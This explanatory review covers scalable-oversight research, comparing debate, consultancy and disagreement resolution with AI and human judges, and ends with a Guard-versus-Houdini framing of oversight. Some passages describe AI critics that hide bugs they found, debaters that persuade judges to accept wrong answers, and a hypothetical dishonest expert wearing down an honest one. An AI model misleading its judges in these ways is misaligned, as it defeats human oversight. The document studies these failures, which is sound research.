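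One success was on a problem called "Construct a tree". Given a number of nodes, *n*, and a target, *s*, the program must build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or answer "No" if none exists. The proposed program rejected targets below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, reached when every node except the root is attached directly to it. With 3 nodes the total is at least 5, so a target of 3 is impossible, yet the program answered "Yes". The judge in the debate rejected the program, but a judge who saw only the program approved it after working through the problem's own examples and one trivial case.

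In the full transcript, the critic agrees with the program, although both the paper's summary and the first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* say that the critic pointed out the minimum and the judge then confirmed it. While preparing its speech, the critic worked out the correct minimum and noticed that the program would fail with 2 nodes and a target of 2. It kept defending the program instead of reporting the bug because its instructions did not allow it to change its position. The judge found the bug by trying 3 nodes and a target of 3. It may have done so unaided, or it may have seen the critic's reasoning, which appears in the record of the speech.

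The other success is a puzzle whose proposed grid was wrong in 165 cells. The critic noticed that the grid contained a second copy of the input, which a similar example lacked, but decided that this proved nothing and agreed with the answer. The judge checked the examples, found that the input appeared only once in each, and rejected the answer. Under consultancy, the same judge model had approved it. Here the critic helped by raising a doubt, even though it then dismissed it, and the judge reached a better verdict than the critic by checking that doubt.

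The failure concerns "Blocked Points", where the task is to find the smallest number of grid points to block so that no point within distance *n* of the origin connects to any point farther away. The program printed four times the smallest power of two that is at least *n*. This matches the problem's three examples, but at *n* = 4 it gives 16 instead of 20. According to the researchers, the critic correctly objected that the program fails at *n* = 0, but gpt-oss-20B dismissed the objection by citing a special case that the code did not contain.

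The printed program does contain that special case, and it handles *n* = 0 correctly. The critic was right to disagree, but it had misread the program as printing 4*n*. For example, it claimed that the program prints 12 for *n* = 3, when it prints the correct 16. The judge was right to reject these claims, but it made the mistake of checking the program's other outputs against the proposer's own formula, so it never noticed the error at *n* = 4. Even if the judge had checked everything the critic wrote, it would have found no valid objection.

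The critic's opening in this debate was also the single word "disagree", while the critics in the two successes wrote out their checks. If gpt-oss-120B often opened this way, a judge that saw only the opening had no claim to verify, which could partly explain the 16% in the table. Three debates are too few to overturn scores from hundreds of questions. But the descriptions of these debates draw on the same automated review that produced the verification rates, and no human had spot-checked its labels, so the evidence is weaker for the judge's part in the explanation than for the critic's.

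### Adding math

The team added three sets of olympiad-level math problems when it rewrote the forum post in June 2026. The post reports gains in "five of eight" pairings and no effect in "the other two", which leaves one unaccounted for. In its figures, three pairings have no clear gain: gpt-oss on code, and the pair with Qwen3-4B as judge on both code and math. The eight pairings are not independent, because they come from five pairs of models, three of which the team tested on both code and math.

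| Debater / judge, on math | Answer alone | Open consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

How much debate seems to help depends on the baseline. All three judges did worse after reading the proposer's defence than after reading the answer alone, because the defence persuaded them to approve wrong answers. For gpt-oss-20B, debate scored 6.4 points above consultancy, which the post counts as a gain, but this only brought the judge back to its score with the answer alone. For Qwen3-4B, debate scored 5 points below the answer alone. Debate clearly beat the answer alone in four of the eight cases.

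The team had earlier thought that math problems with only a final answer to check were a poor test. In the first version of the post, they reported that models often reached correct answers through steps that made no sense, even on problems from the previous few months. A critic can then find a real flaw in the reasoning behind a correct answer, and a judge who accepts the criticism will give the wrong verdict.

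### What five pairs leave open

In all five original pairs, the judge checked when the critic had a clear lead and mostly stopped checking when it didn't. No pair combined a much better critic with a judge that ignored it, so the experiment cannot show that checking matters separately from the critic's lead. The researchers call the role of the critic's lead a hypothesis that their data support, not an established law.

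The same problem affects the post's claim that debate helps once a judge passes a capability threshold. The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, gained nothing from debate, but its critic was no better than the judge at labelling answers, so even a judge that used the critic perfectly had little to gain. Showing Qwen3-4B the debates of the much larger Qwen3.5-122B could test the judge's ability on its own. The team tried a different small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, on the smaller model's debates, but discarded the results because it so often got stuck repeating itself.

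All the pairs also matched a judge with a critic from the same model family. Another commenter on the post pointed out that this could help the judge follow the arguments, but could also mean that it shares the critic's blind spots. The team thought shared blind spots were the more likely problem and planned to test pairs from different families.

Faulty answer keys can distort such comparisons too. In the team's February experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems, judges approved 90% of incorrect answers under debate, against 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to bad tests, and their later review flagged 646 of the 1,140 problems. In one problem, the instructions said to count both the start and end dates, which makes January 1 to January 10 ten days, but the test was written for nine. Debaters who reasoned carefully convinced the judge that ten was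 right, and the judge was scored as wrong. Some of the earlier disappointing results for debate on code may have the same cause.

The protocol also differs from debate as Irving's team conceived it, because the critic may agree and both sides can win. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 called the protocol a "scaffolded grader" and argued that scalable oversight needs tests in which a debater has a reason to mislead the judge. These experiments involved no training, so the critics had not learned which false objections a judge would accept. Even so, on code they raised false objections to correct programs for 3% to 11% of all answers, compared with less than 2% on the puzzles, probably because a wrong trace through a program looks plausible to a judge that cannot run it.

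Elasky and colleagues recommend comparing the critic's labels with the judge's on a small sample of questions with known answers before relying on debate. This is easy for coding, but for research plans and experiment designs, which they name as the eventual purpose, someone would first have to establish which answers are right.

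## Can a better judge change which protocol is best?

Debate leaves the judge to decide between two opposed experts, which a weak judge may be unable to do. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a protocol that requires less of the judge: two AI experts who disagree try to settle the question between themselves, and the judge comes in only at the end. The weakest judges did better with this protocol than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate. If that pattern is real, judge strength affects which protocol is best as well as how much a protocol helps. The change in which protocol is best would hold on any accuracy scale, because the two accuracy curves cross.

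### How disagreement resolution works

1. Both experts answer a multiple-choice question independently and write out their reasoning in four or five steps.
2. If their answers differ, each expert reads the other's answer and reasoning. It lists every specific conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption, and notes whose argument is stronger on each.
3. Each expert keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
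4. The experts repeat this until they agree, for at most five turns.
5. The judge reads both final positions and gives a verdict. It may reject an answer the experts agree on.

In debate, the same two experts also begin with their own answers, but each must defend its answer for five rounds, whatever it learns from the other. Jiang and colleagues modeled the alternative on human mediators, who help people reach agreement instead of deciding who is right. They also drew on "double crux", a technique in which two people look for the one point their disagreement depends on.

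One of their examples is a puzzle about making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. The task is to identify the correct intermediate result, which is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o started with 6 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 3/7. On the first turn each adopted the other's answer, so they still disagreed, and on the second both switched back. On the third, GPT-4o moved to 3/7, and Claude, which had noticed that GPT-4o's solution, 3 × 7 + 3, leaves out a 7, stayed there. The judge approved 3/7. In the debate on the same puzzle, GPT-4o had to defend 6 to the end, Claude made the same objection, and the judge again chose 3/7.

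### Comparing the protocols

The questions came from GPQA; SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate subjects; and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set spanning more than 100 subjects. Jiang and colleagues used two pairs of experts and kept only the 620 questions on which the experts disagreed and exactly one was right. The main judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. In a further baseline, the judge read arguments from two consultants, each of which defended its own answer over five turns without seeing what the other wrote.

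| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Two independent consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better expert alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

The judge alone had to choose among all the options. A judge who hears from the experts chooses between only two answers, one of them right, so random guessing scores 50%. About 30 points of the gain over direct answering therefore come from narrowing the options, and debate on average added nothing beyond that. Disagreement resolution did add to it, and beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, dataset and expert pair. But always believing the better expert would have been more accurate overall. Disagreement resolution beat the better expert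 only with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, by 2.7 points.

Two independent consultants are a stronger rival to debate than Jiang and colleagues suggest. They write that the interactive protocols generally did better than this baseline, but in their results it beat debate between the same experts in 8 of the 12 combinations. On coding problems, by contrast, a second consultant had added little to the first.

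### Why the judge hardly matters once the experts agree

To test whether the ranking of protocols depends on the judge, the researchers added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three judges on each dataset by their scores without help. Disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. The researchers think a strong judge can follow a complex debate and learn from the conflict, while a weak judge finds it easier to check an agreed answer than to decide between two sophisticated arguments.

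Their Theorem 2 gives part of the reason. Under disagreement resolution, the judge's accuracy is approximately:

P(experts agree on the right answer) + P(experts still disagree) × P(judge picks the right side)

Judge strength affects only the last factor. Suppose the experts agree on the right answer 60% of the time, agree on the wrong one 36% of the time and disagree 4% of the time. Accuracy would be 62% if the judge settled disagreements by coin toss, and 64% if the judge always picked the right side. In debate the experts never agree, so the same improvement in the judge would raise accuracy from 50% to 100%.

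In the experiment, the experts ended in agreement at least 96% of the time. Replacing Gemma-3-4B with GPT-4o-mini as judge changed accuracy under disagreement resolution by at most 3.7 points on any dataset. Under debate, the same replacement changed accuracy by 4.5 to 22.4 points, and sometimes lowered it. This comparison is better evidence than the three tiers that disagreement resolution is insensitive to the judge, because it covers both pairs of experts.

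The formula assumes that every judge, weak or strong, nearly always accepts an answer the experts agree on. A strong judge that could spot a wrong consensus would gain more than the theorem allows. The instructions may have discouraged judges from rejecting agreed answers. They told the judge whether the experts agreed and asked it to rely more on logical coherence than on its own knowledge of the subject, though they allowed it to overrule an agreed answer.

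Theorem 3 compares debate with disagreement resolution. In debate, a sufficiently weak judge is right only about half the time, so disagreement resolution does better if the experts agree on the right answer more than half the time. By the theorem, they will if they are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Let β be the average squared gap between an expert's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the expert is right and 0 if it is wrong. By the proof, the experts agree on the right answer with probability at least 1 − 8β.

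That guarantee beats a coin toss only if β is below 0.0625. The researchers recorded "high" confidence as 0.75, so even an expert that is always highly confident and always right scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625, which is not below the threshold. The measured scores were 0.07 to 0.14 when an expert kept or adopted the right answer and 0.41 to 0.55 when it kept or adopted the wrong one. The theorem shows that disagreement resolution could beat debate for weak judges, but it can't explain why disagreement resolution did so in this experiment.

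### Agreeing on the wrong answer

When a protocol takes work away from the judge, the judge stops catching mistakes. GPT-4o-mini accepted the experts' agreed answer in 363 of 365 cases when the experts were GPT-4o and Claude, and in all 242 cases when they were GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2. Its accuracy figures imply that at least 215 of those 607 answers were wrong. This is close to OpenTrust, the imaginary protocol from the first section in which the judge accepts whatever it is told.

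The quality of the verdict then depends on whether the experts concede when they should. Jiang and colleagues report how often each expert kept or changed a right or wrong answer, so we can calculate how often it conceded in each situation.

| Expert | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

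GPT-4o gave up its answer almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, so the outcome depended mostly on Claude. Claude was only slightly more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 were better at changing their answers only when they should, and their pair did much better under this protocol. On Humanity's Last Exam, the discussion between the two experts made accuracy much worse. Claude's first answers were right on 64% of the questions, but GPT-4o-mini reached the right answer on only 39% after the discussion.

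The experts' stated confidence was little help in spotting when they dropped a right answer for a wrong one. GLM-4.6's calibration scores imply that it claimed high confidence at least 95% of the time when it did this, and at least 93% of the time when it kept a right answer.

Other work on groups of AI models has found similar problems. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), at least one member of a team of Ministral-3-8B models found the right answer to 53.0% of a set of hard math problems, but the team's final answer was right on only 20.7%. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that consensus in groups of three usually settled on the initial majority answer, right or wrong. Changing answers can also help, however. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), GPT-4o agents in groups of five switched to a right answer more often than to a wrong one when another agent had the right answer.

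One way to keep the judge useful is to call on it only when the experts' agreement looks doubtful. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three different models discuss multiple-choice questions for four rounds and state a probability for each option. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and on 23.9% of those they ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer. On GPQA the share was 28.9%.

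The researchers averaged the models' probabilities and kept every option above a cut-off, which they set using questions with known answers. If more than one option remained, the question went to a human. This flagged 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers on MMLU-Pro and 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. But in law it flagged nearly every answer, right or wrong, and in math it caught only 11.4% of the wrong answers. A simple rule that flagged any question whose top answer had a probability below 95% did about as well overall.

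### Does the ranking really reverse?

Jiang and colleagues' formula suggests that a better judge could change which protocol is best. As the judge improves, accuracy under disagreement resolution barely changes while accuracy under debate should rise, so a good enough judge will do better with debate. How good it has to be depends on the experts. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, the judge would have to pick the right side in more than about 68% of debates. With GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, even a judge that guessed at random would do better with debate, because the experts so often agreed on the wrong answer.

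The evidence that such a reversal actually occurred is weaker. The tier comparison used only GPT-4o and Claude, with 367 questions. If debate and disagreement resolution led to different outcomes, one right and one wrong, on 40% of those questions, chance alone could shift a tier's average by about 6.5 points either way. The 6.3-point gain for the weakest judges is then borderline, and the losses for the stronger judges are well within the range chance could produce.

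The tiers are also shaky. On GPQA, Gemma-3-4B answered 33 of 126 questions correctly without help and GPT-4o-mini answered 31, so Gemma ranked higher by two questions. Both scores are about what guessing among four options would give. Gemma also outranked GPT-4o-mini on Humanity's Last Exam, but not on SuperGPQA, so the "weakest judge" is not the same model on every dataset.

When the results are grouped by model, disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 7.3 points for Gemma-3-4B and 1.3 points for GPT-4o-mini over the three datasets. If the tier figures are simple averages over the datasets, GPT-4 must have done about 9 points worse with disagreement resolution than with debate. This reversal is larger than the tiers suggest, but it comes entirely from one judge that first appeared in 2023. If GPT-4 scored about 56% with disagreement resolution, as the other two judges did with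 these experts, it scored about 65% with debate, which is about what a judge would have scored by always believing Claude.

Jiang and colleagues left out GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 because the judges did not differ significantly in ability on those questions. That is a fair reason, since GPT-4o-mini and Gemma had identical unaided scores on two of the three datasets. But disagreement resolution beat debate by 8 to 27.5 points in all six combinations with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 as the experts, so the reversal has not been seen with any other experts.

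Another check shows how much the results depend on the choice of questions. To test whether disagreement resolution was just favouring the better expert, the researchers discarded questions at random until each expert was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations. But for GPT-4o-mini on SuperGPQA, with GPT-4o and Claude as experts, a 3.6-point loss became a 9-point gain. That 12.6-point swing is larger than the 10-point difference between the weakest judges and the next tier.

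For GPT-4o and Claude, two independent consultants also beat both interactive protocols on average with the two weaker judges. If a third option did better than both debate and disagreement resolution, a change in which of those two ranked higher would not decide which protocol to use.

Independent evidence supports the claim that debate depends more on the judge, but not necessarily on the judge's strength. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of models whether another model's answer contained a mistake. In their collaborative protocol, the models add missing evidence and concede good points before a judge decides. They measured performance with the F2 score, which rewards catching mistakes more than avoiding false alarms. Changing the judge moved the average score by 0.03 points under the collaborative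 protocol and by 22.88 under competitive debate.

Each judge in that study was the same model as one of the debaters, so the judges weren't weaker overseers. Their strength also doesn't explain the difference. Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 alone and Llama 3.1 70B scored 77.3. When the two debated each other, debate scored 62.1 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 71.0 with Llama, so it scored higher with the judge that was worse alone. The collaborative protocol scored 83.5 and 83.1.

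### If one expert is dishonest

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest. They say a dishonest expert would harm debate and disagreement resolution similarly, but they didn't test this. In their closest experiment, they told one expert to flatter the other and reach agreement quickly. This barely changed accuracy on GPQA, but the expert wasn't trying to get a wrong answer accepted.

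The two protocols are probably not equally vulnerable. Debate requires the honest expert to keep objecting until the end, whereas disagreement resolution allows it to give in. Suppose a dishonest expert insists on a wrong answer every turn, and an honest expert that starts with the right one gives in as often as in the table above. Claude would still hold the right answer after five turns in about 5% of cases, and Kimi K2 in about 21%. These are rough estimates, because the rates in the table come from discussions in which both experts were trying to find the truth, and a lie might be less persuasive than an honest mistake. But once the honest expert has given in, the judge sees two experts who agree, and GPT-4o-mini overruled such an agreement in only 2 of 607 cases.

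## Do human judges gain more from debate than AI judges?

Every judge in the previous two sections was an AI model. People had judged well in debates about stories they couldn't read, and they gained at least as much from debate as AI judges did. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a comparison of human and AI judges on questions where no information was hidden from the judge.

They chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules, exascale computers and supersonic aircraft. For each, they wrote a true and a false general claim, for instance that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft, and ten pairs of specific statements in line with those claims. One true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false statement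 paired with it is that the country paid for exploratory research and then decided the idea wasn't viable.

Each participant chose between the general claims, then between the specific statements, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of at most 100 words, and chose again. In the debate on supersonic flight, one side points out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, and the other argues that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. The study recruited about 690 people online and kept the answers of 507, each of whom judged only one debate or consultancy. About half initially believed the false general claim.

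### How people changed their minds

The 92 people in the main debate group went from 41.3% correct to 57.6% (p = .028). The 80 people in assigned consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Of the people who had been right, 44% switched to the wrong answer after a consultancy, compared with 11% after a debate. Of those who had been wrong, 41% switched to the right answer after a consultancy and 35% after a debate. Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57 to 73, the largest rise of any single-judge protocol, but did not improve average accuracy.

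After a debate, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people who began with the false general belief, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy also rose among people who began with the true belief, from 62% to 70%, whereas it would have fallen towards 50% if debate had merely confused people into guessing.

The 16-point gain is probably too large, because this group happened to start low. Two more groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group (127 people) and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other (105 people). Across all three groups, it rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, about 10 points. Of these 324 people, 58 switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

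Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. The paper reports no direct test between the two for human judges. Final accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, a difference that chance would produce about a quarter of the time with groups this small. The difference between the two groups' changes in accuracy is larger, at 19 points, and would be significant at the usual 5% level, but over half of it comes from the debate group having started 10 points lower. Comparing all 324 debate judges with the 80 consultancy judges gives a 13-point difference in changes, with a p-value of about 0.10.

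### Eight AI judges on the same questions

The AI judges answered alone, then read a debate and answered again. The table shows their accuracy when they were given no instructions about what to believe. The last column gives the change in the number of wrong answers.

| Judge | Before | After debate | Change in points | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (all three groups) | 48.5% | 58.6% | +10.2 | −20% |
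| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 | −43% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.6 | −37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 | +6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6.3 | +43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 | +30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 | +45% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 | +90% |

Among the AI models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The paper directly compares debate with consultancy only for Claude Sonnet 4. Without instructions about beliefs, that model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after a consultancy, and its final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two protocols.

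Human judges gained the most accuracy from debate in percentage points, but debate eliminated a larger share of errors for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, although Gemini's improvement amounts to six verdicts out of 198. Whether people gain more than the best AI judges therefore depends on the measure. People gained more than the three small open models on both measures, because those models lost accuracy.

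Much of their loss came from a preference for whichever argument they read first. Llama was right in 83.3% of debates when the argument for the true statement came first, and in 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Even in the favourable order, Gemma did slightly worse than it had alone, so order doesn't explain all of its loss. The researchers found no such effect in Claude Sonnet 4.

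### Is this an effect of judge strength?

Judge strength, measured as accuracy without help, had no simple relationship to the gain from debate. People were the weakest judges and gained accuracy, the small models were the next weakest and lost accuracy, and the strongest models had both gains and losses. The distance between judge and debater doesn't explain the results either. Carro and colleagues place people and the small open models together at the largest distance from Claude Opus 4.5, yet debate helped people and hurt the models.

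A more likely explanation is that the starting score measured what the judge already knew. Gemma-3-4B knows more about exascale computers than the average person, but it is much worse at deciding between two opposing arguments. Someone who has never thought about supersonic flight may recognise the name Concorde and see at once which side is right. The researchers similarly suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The models' training data probably already contained the correct facts, so debate could add little, while a polished false argument could mislead them.

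To start the AI judges where people started, the researchers told each model in its instructions that it believed either the true or the false general claim. All five large models then began between 50% and 54% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Both gains were significant and about as large as people's. The other three models moved by less than 2 points. For GPT-5.2, debate raised accuracy from 86% to 99% when the model was given the true belief and lowered it from 17% to 6% when it was given the false one.

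That makes the contrast in the paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, too strong. Giving a model a belief through its instructions is a poor way to simulate ignorance. Carro and colleagues instructed the model to answer from its assigned perspective, set aside its general knowledge, and change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. As they acknowledge, a model that stuck to a false belief may have been following the first instruction.

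The questions have problems too, because no experts checked the statements. On 3D printing, for example, a judge counts as mistaken for believing that nobody has yet printed a human organ, though that belief is arguably correct for complex organs such as kidneys.

People who had read a debate were still far less accurate than any of the five large models answering alone. Someone who wanted the right answer would do better to ask GPT-4o (86%) than to hold a debate for a person (59%). A debate is worth holding only if there is reason to doubt the model's honesty, and then it is useful in the cases where the model is wrong.

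### Debates about COVID-19

People with strong opinions are a harder test, and an earlier study deliberately recruited them. From a pool of 650 people, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) selected 34 who accepted mainstream science on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. These judges assessed 121 claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim using reference sources, and judges could question them over three rounds. Each protocol had 448 sessions.

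| Judges' accuracy before and after | Debate | Assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

This study compared the protocols directly, and debate's 10-point lead in final accuracy was significant (p < 0.01). The 7-point gain is close to the 10 points in the later study, even though these judges started well above chance and had lived through the topic.

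The paper's abstract describes the improvement as largest for judges with mainstream beliefs, at 15.2 points, against 4.7 for sceptics. Those figures are debate's lead over consultancy. Debate itself helped both groups by 7 points, and its lead differs because consultancy misled the mainstream judges and helped the sceptics a little. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, only 39.5% of the mainstream judges kept it, compared with 60.9% of the sceptics. The difference in debate's lead between the groups is uncertain, since a model that accounted for repeated judgments by the same person found no significant interaction between belief and protocol (p = 0.13).

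AI judges were about as accurate as people after these debates. GPT-4o scored 69.8%, Qwen2.5-7B 70.7% and people 70.1%. Qwen was 19 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, nearly twice the difference for people, which suggests that a single persuasive adviser misled Qwen more easily than it misled people. But Rahman and colleagues compare the judges' final scores, which don't show which judge improved most on its own first answer.

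They also had GPT-4o judge in the role of each human participant, using that person's age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. These judges scored 78.5% when the debaters had the profile and 77.3% when they didn't, better than both the people and GPT-4o without a profile. In the later study, models with planted beliefs did no better than people. Carro and colleagues suggest the difference may come from how much a model still relies on its own knowledge when its instructions contradict it.

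### When people know which answer the AI prefers

In both experiments, the judge didn't know which answer the stronger model would have given if asked. Ordinary users of an AI system see its answer and may be inclined to trust it. Recchia and colleagues tested two ways of helping people in that position, using older OpenAI models.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to GPT-3.5, which they knew was right most of the time but not always. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, a kind of one-round debate. They reached 73% accuracy, against 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither group beat GPT-3.5's direct answers, which were right 75% of the time.

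The arguments did help on questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. People who had read both sides answered these more accurately (p < .001), although the comparison was unplanned. Kenton and colleagues found the same with AI judges of open debate. But the arguments also made people less inclined to follow GPT-3.5 in general, and since it was usually right, overall accuracy barely improved.

The second experiment gave people much more time. The 106 participants, mostly freelancers who had done well on a smaller version of the task, answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Participants with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, so the list didn't help. GPT-4 alone scored 75%. After doing research, both groups became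 more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

Debate has helped people who were new to a question, but it has not yet helped them do better than they would by simply deferring to a model that is usually right.

### Panels of judges

If one human judge is right 59% of the time, several together might do better. Jury theory predicts this when judges' mistakes are independent. Carro and colleagues tested it by sorting 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counting each group's votes afterwards.

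Majority voting took the groups from 43.1% right before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence took them from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains are over 19 points and significant (p = .028), but voting contributed less than that suggests. When judges are independent, a majority vote moves accuracy further from 50%, in whichever direction the individual judges already lean. Three judges who are each right 48.5% of the time will be right as a group 47.7% of the time, and if each is right 58.6% of the time, the group will be right 62.8% of the time. That alone would turn a gain of 10 points into one of 15. Compared with a single judge who has read the debate, a majority vote adds about 4 points and triples the human time. Weighting by confidence got two more of the 72 groups right than majority voting did.

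Discussing the debate did not clearly improve human judges' accuracy. In one condition, two to four people discussed it in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes, with one of the researchers as moderator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be chance.

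Discussion among copies of the same AI judge could reduce accuracy. The accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with planted beliefs fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to agree on an answer (p = .022). A judge in the minority after the debate changed its answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. Panels of seven drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion (p = .006). Their members also had different invented backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of backgrounds helped.

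### Do better human judges gain more?

We would learn the most about judge strength from this comparison, but there is very little data on it. None of the experiments described here compared trained and untrained human judges, or tested whether judges' reasoning ability affected how much they gained from debate.

Confidence is the closest substitute for a measure of judge strength. Each confidence group's gain from debate can be calculated from how often Rahman and colleagues' judges changed their minds. Judges who started with a confidence below 40 gained about 20 points, those between 40 and 70 about 11, and those above 70 about 1. The most confident judges were also the most accurate at the start, at about 70% compared with 57% for the least confident, so debate helped the weaker judges most in this sample.

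The first figure rests on only 30 sessions. It may also reflect stubbornness more than ability, because 62% of the least confident judges who began with a wrong answer corrected it, while only a third of the most confident did. Carro and colleagues found a smaller, non-significant difference in the same direction, with less confident judges gaining about 4 points more than the others.

Confidence after a debate is more useful because it helps identify which verdicts to trust. In the same study, people were right in 61% of all their verdicts, 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75, and 75% of those with at least 85, which made up only about a quarter of the total. An overseer who can leave some questions unsettled could use the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else. Among AI judges with planted beliefs, confidence followed the planted belief, whether it was true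 or false.

Only the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues measured participants' ability, using reasoning tests at the end. Accuracy on the main questions correlated weakly with numeracy (0.25) and more weakly with the ability to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises (0.15). It did not correlate significantly with scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test 2, which measures how well people resist tempting wrong answers. Because each person answered only four questions, luck accounts for most of the differences between their scores and pulls any correlation towards zero. If people's true accuracy averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a measured correlation of 0.25 would correspond to a true one of about 0.6. Numeracy could therefore matter a good deal for accuracy, but the correlation doesn't show whether numerate people gained more from reading both arguments.

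In the second experiment, experience in medicine, law or invented languages did not predict how much probability people put on the right answer. Neither experiment showed a clear benefit from financial incentives. In the first, offering some people a bonus for good questioning made no significant difference. The second paid one wave of participants $15 for each correct answer on most of the questions, but that wave also had different instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the payment.

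The effect of practice is just as hard to assess. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges questioned debaters about science-fiction stories and learned the correct answer after every debate so that they could adjust their approach. Only 3 of the 19 judges had neither competitive debating experience nor training in legal argument, which is too few to compare novices with experienced judges.

A third of these judges' mistakes came from ending the session too early, either after a single round or right after changing their minds, before the debaters could answer the judge's latest reasoning. The researchers expect that more training would reduce such mistakes. A rule that adds one more round whenever the judge has just switched sides might prevent some of them without any training.

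## What happens when the overseen systems get stronger along with the judge?

A lab that upgrades its debaters can often upgrade its AI judge at the same time, whereas human judges improve slowly. Whether oversight gets easier or harder depends on which side gains more. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this for debate and three other settings. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to get something past it. In debate, the judge is the Guard, the debaters are the Houdini, and the Guard wins by choosing the right answer.

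### Two ratings for every model

The team paired every Guard model with every Houdini model and recorded how often the Guard won. They condensed the results into chess-style Elo ratings. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

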